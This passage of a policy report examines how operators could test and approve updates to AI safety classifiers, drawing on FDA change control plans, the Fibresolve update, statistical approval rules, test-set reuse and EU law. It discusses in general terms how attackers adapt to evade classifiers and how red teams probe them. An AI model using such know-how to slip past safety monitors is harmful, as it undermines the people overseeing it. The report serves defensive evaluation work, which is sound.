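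The plan has two acceptance criteria. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must not fall below the original device's by more than a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance the test tolerates. FDA's example uses letters in place of numbers, but FDA says a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible.

Suppose the original program detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The company runs both versions on recordings of 1,000 episodes. The old version catches 30 that the new one misses, and the new one catches 20 that the old one misses, so sensitivity falls by 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4. The update passes because the largest loss in the interval is within the margin. With only 200 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would run from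 a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.1, and the update would fail.

The FDA describes two outcomes. In one, the retrained program meets both criteria, and the company updates the labelling, informs users and releases it without a new submission. In the other, the program has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before but can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to add this to the device's stated uses, which requires a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

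Anthropic's August 2026 biology update was also meant to reduce false alarms, but the company published no limit on how much sensitivity it would give up.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, went through this process recently. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 related diseases. When scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which is sometimes fatal. FDA authorised the first version through the De Novo route, with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

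Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's model with a vision transformer that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the system falls back to version 1. Adding an input such as age is among the changes that FDA's guidance suggests for a PCCP.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two American centres. Teams of specialists had diagnosed idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) in 83 patients and other lung diseases in 217, with surgical tissue to support the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases.

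| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals include zero, so the test doesn't establish that version 2 is better. The protocol required only non-inferiority, with a margin of 10 points for each measure, and version 2 passed easily.

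Readers can also work out the number of regressions from the published figures. The versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so they differed on ten. Version 2 got six more right overall, so it corrected eight errors and made two new ones. Both confidence intervals extend below zero, so each group must have had one new error. Version 2 would therefore have missed one patient with IPF whom version 1 had recognised.

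The gains were also small on the scans the device is meant for. Among 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5% (one more patient out of 40) and specificity rose from 82.5% to 84.5% (two more out of 97). Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients with well-preserved lung function, so the extra inputs didn't help with mild disease. When the researchers left out three groups of patients that earlier studies often exclude, specificity was slightly lower in version 2 (88.0%) than in version 1 (89.0%).

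Forced vital capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so version 2 ran version 1 for them. Including them is fair if the aim is to judge the product as doctors would use it. But the two versions couldn't differ on those patients, so including them would have made a fault in the new model look slightly smaller.

IMVARIA had also used the same 300 patients to validate version 1. Reusing them ruled out differences between patients as the cause of any difference between the versions. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that none of the 300 had been in the training data, but acknowledge that the study is not a new independent validation. The cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so the study couldn't measure how version 2 performs on today's patients. Reuse also lets developers learn from earlier results on the test set, and FDA asks companies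 how they will prevent this.

Some of the authors work for IMVARIA, which keeps the full architecture and training procedure private. They still disclosed weaknesses, including the overlap between the two versions' results. The case shows a company following its plan, but it covers only one update, and a failed update would have been less likely to appear in a journal.

### What a ten-point margin would have let through

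A loss of just under 10 percentage points would have lowered Fibresolve's sensitivity from 41% to 31%. It would have identified about 26 of the 83 patients with IPF instead of 34, losing roughly a quarter of its correct diagnoses. The same loss of specificity would have raised the number of patients wrongly flagged as having IPF from 29 to about 51.

The company could not have counted on a loss that large passing, because the confidence interval also had to stay within the margin. By a rough calculation, if the versions had still disagreed about as rarely as they did, version 2 could have recognised four fewer IPF patients than version 1 and passed, but it would probably have failed with five fewer.

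Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the protocol based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity across all 300 patients, that was 31.0%, 10 points below the estimate. A margin chosen this way depends on how uncertain the company was about version 1, so a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and allowed a larger loss in performance, even though that loss would be no less harmful to patients. For specificity, the lower end was 81.5%, so the same method would have given a margin of about 5 points, half the one in the protocol. The clinical considerations behind the acceptance criteria, which FDA asks companies to explain, are a better basis for the margin.

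A wide margin made practical sense for IMVARIA because, with only 83 IPF patients, an update no worse than the original could easily fail a test with a narrow margin.

Besides setting the margin, the plan required version 2 to meet the endpoints of the original study, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. To show a sensitivity above 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a device would need to recognise at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 did. If that requirement applied to the whole group, it protected patients much better than the margin. Unlike a limit set by a margin from the latest version, a fixed minimum also stays the same however many times the device is updated.

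A 10-point margin would be far too loose for most safety classifiers, because their error rates are much lower than 10%. OpenAI's 2025 monitor for biological risks missed 1.3% of unsafe conversations in a simulation. Adding 10 points would raise that to 11.3%, nearly nine times as many misses. In the worked example, a 10-point rise in the false-alarm rate would increase wrongly flagged messages from 22,750 a day to about 122,700. Operators would do better to set the margin as a proportion of the existing error rate, or as a number of extra misses they are prepared to defend.

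### How many devices have a plan, and how many are retrained?

Few AI devices have a PCCP. Of the 1,016 authorised by the end of 2024, Carvalho and colleagues count 15 that had one, or about 1.5%. The share is higher among new devices. IntuitionLabs, a vendor relaying another firm's count, gives 10.2% for devices cleared in 2025. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, reports plans for 3 of the 27 AI devices authorised that month, or about 11%. The last two figures come from firms with services to sell, but they are similar. The overall share will rise slowly even if more new devices have plans, because the maker of an older device must file a new submission to add one.

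RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues on AI devices from 2023 to 2025. They called the low use of PCCPs a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. The FDA considers PCCPs optional, and a company that plans no significant updates doesn't need one. Low use would be a problem mainly if companies were holding back updates that would help patients.

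Older evidence suggests that companies seldom retrained their models. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced 416 AI devices through FDA records up to July 2023. Companies had updated 101 of them at least once, but reported retraining on new data for only six. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new task, such as extending wrist fracture software to detect fractures in ankles and elbows. The median time from one approval to the next was 17 months.

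Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have more to gain from advertising new features than from improving an existing model, and that data, computing and regulation make retraining expensive. Their count may be too low, because another 22 devices had unexplained model changes, some of which could have been retraining, and the records leave out changes too small to need a submission. The records also predate the final guidance, so they can't show whether PCCPs have since encouraged companies to retrain.

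Critics of the ordinary rule argue that locking a model can also harm patients. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a locked model can perform worse in settings unlike those it was trained on, while data that could improve it go unused. An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this argument but also shows the danger of retraining. They trained each model to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three American hospitals, then retrained it on 5,000 images from another. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray showing the condition above a random one that doesn't.

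Retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average but lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. For example, the AUC of a model from the National Institutes of Health rose from 0.645 to 0.883 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 on its original patients. A company that tested only at the new hospital would have missed the drop. A PCCP could require tests on the original patients as well, or limit the retrained version to the new hospital.

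Another criticism is that outsiders can't easily check how well the plans work. FDA recommends that companies publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the required results, but lets them leave out trade secrets. For devices authorised in 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that companies reported performance measures inconsistently. FDA also doesn't see the test results for an update before release. It relies on companies to keep the records they would otherwise have submitted, and on the threat of enforcement if they don't follow the plan. The available counts show how many devices have plans, but not how many updates companies have made under them or how patients fared afterwards.

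### Where safety classifiers differ

A safety classifier's protocol would need to test each version against new attempts to evade it as well as a fixed test set, because people who misuse AI models look for ways past the classifier. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis aren't trying to evade Fibresolve, so scans from 2018 or earlier could still serve as test cases in 2026, although scanners and patient populations change.

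Attackers would also learn from a published test set. An operator could publish the acceptance criteria and overall results but show the test cases only to an outside evaluator.

Safety classifiers also change much faster than medical devices. The median time between approvals of a device is 17 months, whereas Anthropic changed two of Fable 5's classifiers within nine weeks of the model's launch. A plan could cover frequent retraining on newly reported attacks, because the method and acceptance criteria could stay the same each time, but it could not cover a change that nobody had foreseen. In its August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what counted as harmful biology content, which changed the reference standard, as in FDA's ventilator example. A device maker that made such a change would have needed a new submission unless its plan had specified the new rules.

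The largest difference is that safety classifiers have no equivalent of FDA. FDA can refuse to authorise a plan, and a company that departs from its authorised plan can lose the right to sell its device. Current laws place some duties on AI developers, but no agency approves classifier updates in advance under a scheme like section 515C. An operator that adopted a PCCP voluntarily would write the plan, approve it and judge the results itself. If an update failed a test, the operator could loosen the acceptance criterion and release the update the same day.

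An operator could separate some of these roles by having the plan approved by staff who don't report to the team that builds the classifier. It could also give a dated copy of the plan to an outside evaluator before testing begins. The evaluator could then tell whether the operator had changed the criteria after seeing the results, but would have no power to stop the release.

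## How much testing does an update need, and can repeated updates erode safety?

An operator that sets its acceptance criteria in advance still has to decide how many labelled examples to test each update on. With too few, whether an update passes depends largely on chance. A number that is large enough for one update may be too small for a long series, because small losses can add up even when every test result is correct.

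### The test for one update

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful messages, and its operator will accept a retrained version that misses up to 1 percentage point more. This 1-point allowance is called the non-inferiority margin. The test starts from the hypothesis that the new version's true miss rate is at least 1 point higher than the old version's. The operator releases the new version only if the test results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, a version that is exactly 1 point worse has a 1-in-20 chance of passing.

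The non-inferiority rule is less likely to release a worse model than a rule that allows any update whose tests show no statistically significant loss. In an example from *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026), the new model is really 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The "no significant loss" rule would release that model 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time. The non-inferiority rule also gives a team that wants its update released a reason to test it thoroughly, because collecting less data makes the rule harder to pass. Less data makes the "no significant loss" rule easier to pass, because a noisy test rarely finds a significant loss.

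The difference can grow when an operator checks many groups of users. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update tested on 32 groups with 512 examples each, where one group's loss slightly exceeded the tolerance. The lax rule, with the standard adjustment for testing many groups, allowed the release in 99.7% of trials. A rule that only compared each measured loss with the tolerance allowed it in 41%, and the non-inferiority rule allowed it in 2.6%.

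### How many harmful examples?

The operator also wants a good update to pass. With 80% power, a version that is exactly as good as the old one passes four times out of five. If the operator tests each version on its own sample, the number of harmful examples needed per version is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*m*(1 − *m*) / *δ*²,

where *m* is the miss rate, *δ* is the margin, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% error and 80% power. For a miss rate of 5% and a margin of 1 point, this comes to about 5,900 examples for each version.

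Running both versions on the same examples takes far fewer. If *q* is the share of examples on which they disagree, the formula becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *q* / *δ*².

If the versions disagree on 2% of the harmful examples, the operator needs about 1,240 harmful examples. This number is smaller because the versions' mistakes overlap. If each version missed 5% independently, they would disagree on 9.5% of examples, and the formula would again give about 5,900.

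The two versions make the same decision on about 1,215 of the 1,240 examples, so the result depends on the other 25. Suppose the new version misses 14 that the old one caught and catches 11 that the old one missed. The net loss is 3 messages, or 0.24 points, and the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 points, so the update passes. If the split were 15 to 10, the upper end would be about 1.07 points and the update would fail. One wrong label could therefore change whether the update passes, so it makes sense for a second person to check all 25 labels before anyone acts on the result.

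The figure of 1,240 examples is for a fairly weak classifier. The number needed rises as the miss rate falls, provided the margin stays at a fifth of the miss rate and disagreements shrink in proportion to it. At a miss rate of 1.3%, which OpenAI reported for its biological-risk monitor in 2025, the operator would need about 4,800 examples.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to test than the miss rate. In the worked example of one million messages a day, where the classifier flags 2.3% of harmless messages, testing to a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 278,000 harmless messages per version with separate samples. The service receives that many in under seven hours and could use them with almost no labelling, because all but one message in 10,000 is harmless. An operator can measure false alarms precisely within a day but may need months to measure misses at all well.

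### Labelling only the disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) compares two versions using only the items on which they disagree, because items on which they agree can't show which is better. Both versions score live traffic, and people label a sample of the items on which the versions differ. If the versions differ on a smaller share of traffic than the largest acceptable increase in error rate, the update can't have exceeded that limit, and nobody needs to label anything.

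In tests on 785 pairs of old and new models, mostly classifiers for text, documents and images, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Those that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic at random. The tests also showed that engineers' expectations can be a poor predictor of harm. Storing the models' weights at lower precision barely changed accuracy, but heavily compressing the final layer, also meant to save computation, lowered it by a median of 14 points.

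The shortcut without labels doesn't work for misses in live traffic, because harmful messages are too rare. In the worked example they make up 0.01% of traffic, so two versions could agree on 99.99% of messages and still differ on every harmful one. The operator would have to look at the messages that the old version flags and the new one lets through, since every new miss is among them. When the retrained classifier kept its threshold of 2, flags fell from about 22,800 a day to 6,300. Reviewers would therefore have at least 16,500 messages a day to sample from, of which perhaps only five or six would be harmful.

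Balachandran also warns against choosing what to label by its outcome, such as reviewing an item because a user complained about it. For a safety classifier, this would bias the estimate towards false alarms, which users are far more likely to report than misses.

### Rare harms and small languages

An operator would have to read about 12.4 million randomly sampled messages to find 1,240 harmful ones. Collecting messages that the current classifier has flagged would be much quicker, but the current classifier would then have a miss rate of zero on the test set, because the set would contain only messages it had caught. The new version could only match it or do worse, and the test would not show whether the new version catches harmful messages that the current one misses.

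Harmful examples are even scarcer in a language with few messages. If 10 of the 100 harmful messages a day are in a second language, collecting 1,240 of them would take 124 days even if staff found every one. With a tenth as many examples, the smallest margin that gives the same error rate and power is about 3.2 points. That figure is rough because the versions would disagree on only two or three messages. An update could raise the miss rate in that language from 5% to 7% and still have a reasonable chance of passing.

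Requiring an update to pass in every group also makes good updates more likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues show that the operator doesn't need a stricter error level for each group, because a bad update must still pass the test in the group it harms. But if a good update has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten languages, and the results are independent, its chance of passing in all ten is only 11%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,700 harmful examples per language, or 27,000 in total.

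Their one experiment with real data shows how badly a strict test can work on small groups. They retrained small networks that read handwritten digits and had only 35 to 37 test examples of each digit. Every proposed update failed, including those from a second run in which further training had raised average accuracy. Their test used a bound that holds for any distribution of scores. With 36 examples, the bound in its general form allows for about 41 points of error at the 5% level, so even an update with the same score as the old version would have failed.

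When a harm is rare, an operator has to accept a wide margin, spend heavily on extra examples, or update rarely. Written or translated examples can fill some of the gap, but they only measure performance on cases the writers thought of. A small test set can still catch large losses. If two versions agree on all of 300 harmful examples, the operator can rule out a loss of more than 1 percentage point at the 5% level. Versions that disagree on 2% of all such messages would agree on all 300 only about once in 400 tests.

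### How small losses add up

Suppose the operator sets a margin of 3 percentage points and compares each update with the version it replaces. If five updates in a row each raise the miss rate by 2 points, it goes from 5% to 15%. Each update correctly passes its test because it is within the margin, but the classifier ends up missing three times as many harmful messages.

The FDA tries to prevent this bio-creep by asking for comparisons with both the original device and the latest version. In the example, a comparison with the original would have stopped the second update, at 9%.

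*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how well different approval rules prevent bio-creep. It treats approval as online hypothesis testing, which aims to limit errors over a whole sequence of tests when nobody knows how many there will be. In each round a developer may propose a new version, and the approval policy tests it on newly collected cases. An update is acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than the margin and at least one of them improves.

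A developer can get round that rule without intending to. In one simulation with a margin of 5 points, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure it lowered. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower than at the start.

Feng and colleagues define two ways of counting errors over a series:

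- The Bad Approval Count is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of rounds. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so the count includes slow decline.
- The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios allow more errors to a developer that makes real progress. A benchmark is an approved version that has tested as better than the previous benchmark. One ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. The other divides the number of benchmarks that weren't really improvements by the same figure.

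The ratios count benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

A policy that limits either measure has an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when that test drops out of the window. Under the ratios, a new benchmark also adds to the budget. The policy compares each proposal with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure.

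The team compared these two policies with four simpler ones. The table gives average sensitivity at the end of two simulations. Specificity was always within about half a point of sensitivity. In the "steady decline" simulation, proposals got worse in the way just described. In "rise and fall", they improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
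|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Limit the Bad Approval Count | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit the two ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Testing only against the latest version let the classifier decline by about 7 points on both measures over about nine approved updates. Testing only against the original prevented this decline but did badly in the other simulation, where proposals that lost most of the earlier gains could still pass. The two policies with error limits did well in both simulations because they compared each proposal with every previously approved version.

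Strict approval also delayed good updates. In a third simulation, the developer kept retraining on a growing dataset, so most proposals were improvements. All the policies that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 95% by the end, but at different speeds. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 92.2% when every update was approved and 82.5% under the limit on the Bad Approval Count. With a safety classifier, a difference like that would mean more harm got through while better versions waited for approval.

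The results come from 50 runs of each simulation, with invented classifiers and hundreds of correctly labelled new cases in most rounds. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't limit errors forever without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts could review the system in depth every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between.

### When the traffic changes

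The policies also assume that the population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing, the policy that limits the Bad Approval Count ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if the original had been left in place. The policy approved versions that did better on recent data but worse on later data.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method that runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from approving every update to approving none, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The model can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. As long as conditions change by no more than a set amount between rounds, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin. In simulations, the best simple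 strategy depended on how conditions changed, and a version of the method that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best simple one each time.

The paper also shows that a model can become less accurate if it isn't updated. A model trained only on January 2008 data to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews had an average error of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 stars a decade later. On hospital records from 2009 to 2019, approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, though Feng considers that strategy too risky to use in practice.

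A safety classifier could decline to decide by sending a message to a human reviewer or a weaker model, much as Claude Fable 5 hands over flagged biology requests. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The method controls a single measure of loss, while an operator has to limit misses and false alarms separately. It needs correct labels for a representative sample in every round. It also assumes that conditions change gradually, which Feng defends by arguing that changes in a hospital are unlikely to be hostile. Attacks on a safety classifier are hostile, and a single new technique can change what attackers send within a day of its publication. Some strategies are designed for fully adversarial conditions, but the one in the study declined too often on the hospital data and was too cautious on the Yelp reviews.

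When both the model and the test data change, either could cause a drop in the score. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA researchers, proposes measuring three things separately: how much the new model improves on current data, how much performance shifts because the dataset has changed, and how much of its earlier ability the model keeps. A classifier's operator could measure all three by running the old and new versions on both last year's and this year's test sets. If the new version did well on this year's messages but worse than the old version on last year's, it would have lost some of its earlier ability, and attackers could go back to methods it no longer catches.

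Recent work also suggests that small gains are often not real. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested model updates on five collections of datasets, accepting every update that scored higher on validation data and then checking it on data held back from the start. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the model they replaced. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that had appeared to gain half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that had appeared to gain more than 2 points. This is a reason to be suspicious of a release note that reports a gain of a few tenths of a point. However, Sunaryono noticed the pattern only after designing the study, and none of the models faced people trying to evade them.

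### Reusing a locked test set

There may not be enough new harmful examples to test every update on a fresh set. An operator that retrained weekly and tested on 1,240 new harmful examples each time would need about 64,000 a year, but the service in the worked example receives only 36,500. So operators reuse test sets, usually restricting access so that nobody can train on them.

Locking the test examples away is not enough, because the developers still learn from the results. Suppose they build 20 versions that all have a true miss rate of 5%. On a locked set of 1,240 harmful examples, chance alone moves each measured miss rate by about 0.6 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will appear to miss about 3.8%. The developers release that version and report an improvement, but it will still miss 5% of new harmful messages. Real versions share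 many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. If the developers then build 20 more versions by modifying the winner, they begin to fit the quirks of the test set without seeing any of its examples.

Reusing test data can lead to worse models being approved even when the developer learns only whether each version passed. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases and saw only a pass or fail for each. The original was already the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer kept making changes in whatever direction had last passed. With each test at a 10% error level, the chance of approving at least one inferior version was 75%. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when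 it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

In their 2026 simulations, Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for a developer who tests many candidates at once and releases any that pass. With 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance, the developer made a harmful release in 97.5% of trials.

The most reliable remedy is to judge each update on new examples, which also keeps the test close to current traffic. Those examples have to be labelled, and new examples don't stop a 5% chance of a wrong approval each week from adding up over a year. Balachandran proposes dividing one error budget over all future updates, giving the *k*th update a share proportional to 1/*k*², so the total never exceeds the budget. With a 5% budget, the tenth update would get about 0.03%. In the paired example, it would need about 3,600 harmful examples instead of 1,240.

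An operator can also limit how much developers learn from each test. Feng and colleagues release only a pass or fail result, then correct for every way the developer might have responded. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, because each result could lead to a different next version. Dividing a 10% allowed error rate equally among them is safe but very strict. In a simulation with 800 test cases, where most proposals were real improvements, that approach approved two updates on average. A more efficient procedure approved 5.5. It required the developer to describe in advance how the model would change without any test results, and it made a smaller correction when the actual versions stayed close to that plan. The modification protocol in an FDA change control plan could serve as this advance description.

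Under this arrangement, a team told only that its update failed can't tell whether the update missed harassment in Portuguese or instructions for making explosives, so it needs a separate development set to find the fault. Staff who run the locked test would also have to refuse requests for details, even well-meant ones.

Adding random noise to the reported scores makes it harder for developers to tune updates to small differences. In the paired example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points would raise the number of harmful examples needed from 1,240 to about 2,800. Above about 0.4 points, no number of examples would give 80% power. Feng and colleagues report that existing methods with mathematical guarantees need either test sets too large for many fields or very large amounts of noise.

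If labels are scarce, developers can still avoid choosing and testing a version on the same examples. Sunaryono splits the data into three parts, uses two to choose an update and the third to test it, then repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. The method accepts the update only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the gain is above a minimum. On the five collections, the share of accepted updates that weren't improvements fell to 1.7% or less. This safeguard covers a single update decision, so a team that reused the same data for update after update would still face the problem Feng and colleagues describe.

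### Do fixed test sets matter when attackers adapt?

A miss rate is an average over a particular mix of messages, and these calculations assume that future messages will resemble that mix. A sceptic could accept the calculations and still object that they measure the wrong thing, because people who want to get past a safety classifier choose what to send after seeing how it behaves.

In the paired example, suppose the new version can no longer recognise one style of disguised request, and only four of the 1,240 test examples are in that style. A net loss of four messages is 0.3 points, just small enough to pass. Once attackers discover the weakness, many will switch to that style, and the classifier will miss nearly all of their requests. Adding more test examples with the same mix of styles would measure the average more precisely but would not change this.

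Drawing new test cases at random helps a little, because it can reveal weaknesses that a fixed set of tests misses. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses studies of whether one medicine delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as another. Its developers tested each update on randomly drawn scenarios and, as a result, rejected 12 updates that produced too many false positives at sample sizes a fixed grid of tests would have left out. However, random testing isn't aimed at weaknesses in the way an attacker's attempts would be.

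An operator needs both a fixed test set and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to get harmful requests past the system. Red-team testing searches for failures that the fixed set doesn't cover. It should include time spent on the new version itself, because a list of attacks collected earlier is another fixed test set. A red team may find a new style of disguised request within hours, but it is poorly suited to detecting a rise in one language's miss rate from 5% to 7%. A fixed set with enough examples can detect such a change, and it can also show whether the new version still blocks every known attack.

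Red-team results are harder to compare between versions than miss rates, because the number of successful attacks depends on the testers' skill, time and prior knowledge. If testers develop attacks against the old version and then try them on the new one, the new version will look better than it is, because every attack was chosen for beating the old one. A fairer comparison would be to give similar testers equal time on each version, without telling them which is which, and then try every successful attack on both.

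Even then, finding nothing is weak evidence unless the effort was large. Assuming successes come at random at a steady rate, a team that works for 300 hours without one lets the operator rule out a rate above about one per 100 hours for testers of that ability. A determined attacker may have far more time and may be more skilled.

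## What do current laws and developers' policies require when a safety classifier changes?

Whether an operator has to do any of this testing depends on the laws that apply to it and the policies it has published. Several laws now apply to safety classifiers, but most of them regulate products, platforms or powerful AI models, and cover a classifier only when it is part of one of those.

| Rules | Classifiers covered | Change that triggers a duty | Required before release | Who sees the result |
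|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Those that are, or belong to, a high-risk system | A "substantial modification" | A new conformity assessment | Often only the company, unless an authority asks |
| EU AI Act, ban on certain sexual images (from December 2026) | Those on systems that could generate such images | None named, but safeguards must be adequate | No filing | The authority, if it investigates |
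| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Those that limit severe risks from the most capable models | Anything that seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable | An updated report, if the cause is a deliberate change to the model | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act | Moderation systems on very large platforms | A new function likely to have a critical impact on risk | A risk assessment | The European Commission and auditors, and later the public |
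| California's SB 53 | Those that a large developer's published framework relies on | A new or substantially modified frontier model | A transparency report | The public |

### When is an update a "substantial modification"?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, must first complete a conformity assessment. This shows that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, risk management, human oversight and similar matters.

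In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for such a change, even if the system is only used by its existing customer.

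This definition depends on what a change does, so it can cover a new threshold as well as a new model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes a retailer whose staff use the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off score for shortlisting applicants. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another example, the staff retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance changes slightly for some demographic groups. CERRE treats both cases as unclear, and in June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines that might settle them.

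CERRE proposes that the guidelines list changes to safeguards among those that can affect compliance. Its examples are reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds. The test would then cover most kinds of classifier change. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes this proposal, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.

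CERRE also cites a similar definition in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The criteria in draft guidance on that law are whether an update introduces new threats, enables new attacks, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. These criteria suit safety classifiers because an update can make a classifier easier to attack without changing its average error rates.

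Article 43(4) explicitly waives a new assessment for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider set out the changes in the first assessment and in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A classifier that engineers retrain and release as a new version doesn't obviously qualify. To avoid a new assessment, its provider would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned.

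Neither article requires the test methods and acceptance criteria that the FDA expects in a change control plan. CERRE observes that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, so a provider that described every likely retraining in general terms might rarely need a second assessment. In CERRE's reading, however, changes must still stay within the original risk assessment. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform EU medical device law is closer to the FDA scheme. It would let a manufacturer agree a change control plan with its notified body (an organisation authorised to assess products) and then make the listed changes without fresh approval.

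According to CERRE's summary, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets companies doing a new assessment skip tests of anything the modification doesn't affect. That works for a machine with separate parts, but nobody knows which languages or harms are unaffected by retraining a classifier until someone has tested them.

The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. For all of them except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which means the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. A provider whose classifier fell under these rules would judge its own update, much as it would under a voluntary change control plan, although an authority could examine the documents later.

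Assessing each system separately can also miss harm that a change to one system causes in another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the threshold for its alarms on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate. The ratings now mean something different, so the alarms may get worse even though the alarm program hasn't changed. It is possible that neither maker has made a substantial modification. A moderation team that sets its own threshold on a supplier's scores faces the same problem.

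### Is a content filter high-risk?

These duties apply only if the classifier is a high-risk system or part of one, and most content filters probably are neither. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law requires an independent body to assess, such as a lift or a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The law firm Arthur Cox, discussing the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that only the AI Act's definition applies when deciding what is a safety component.

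A general chatbot isn't the relevant kind of product, so its classifier can't be a safety component of one. This is true even of a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, which seems to fit the wording.

A system can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight areas. Mondaq, a legal news site, lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Screening chatbot prompts or social media posts for harmful content is not a separate area.

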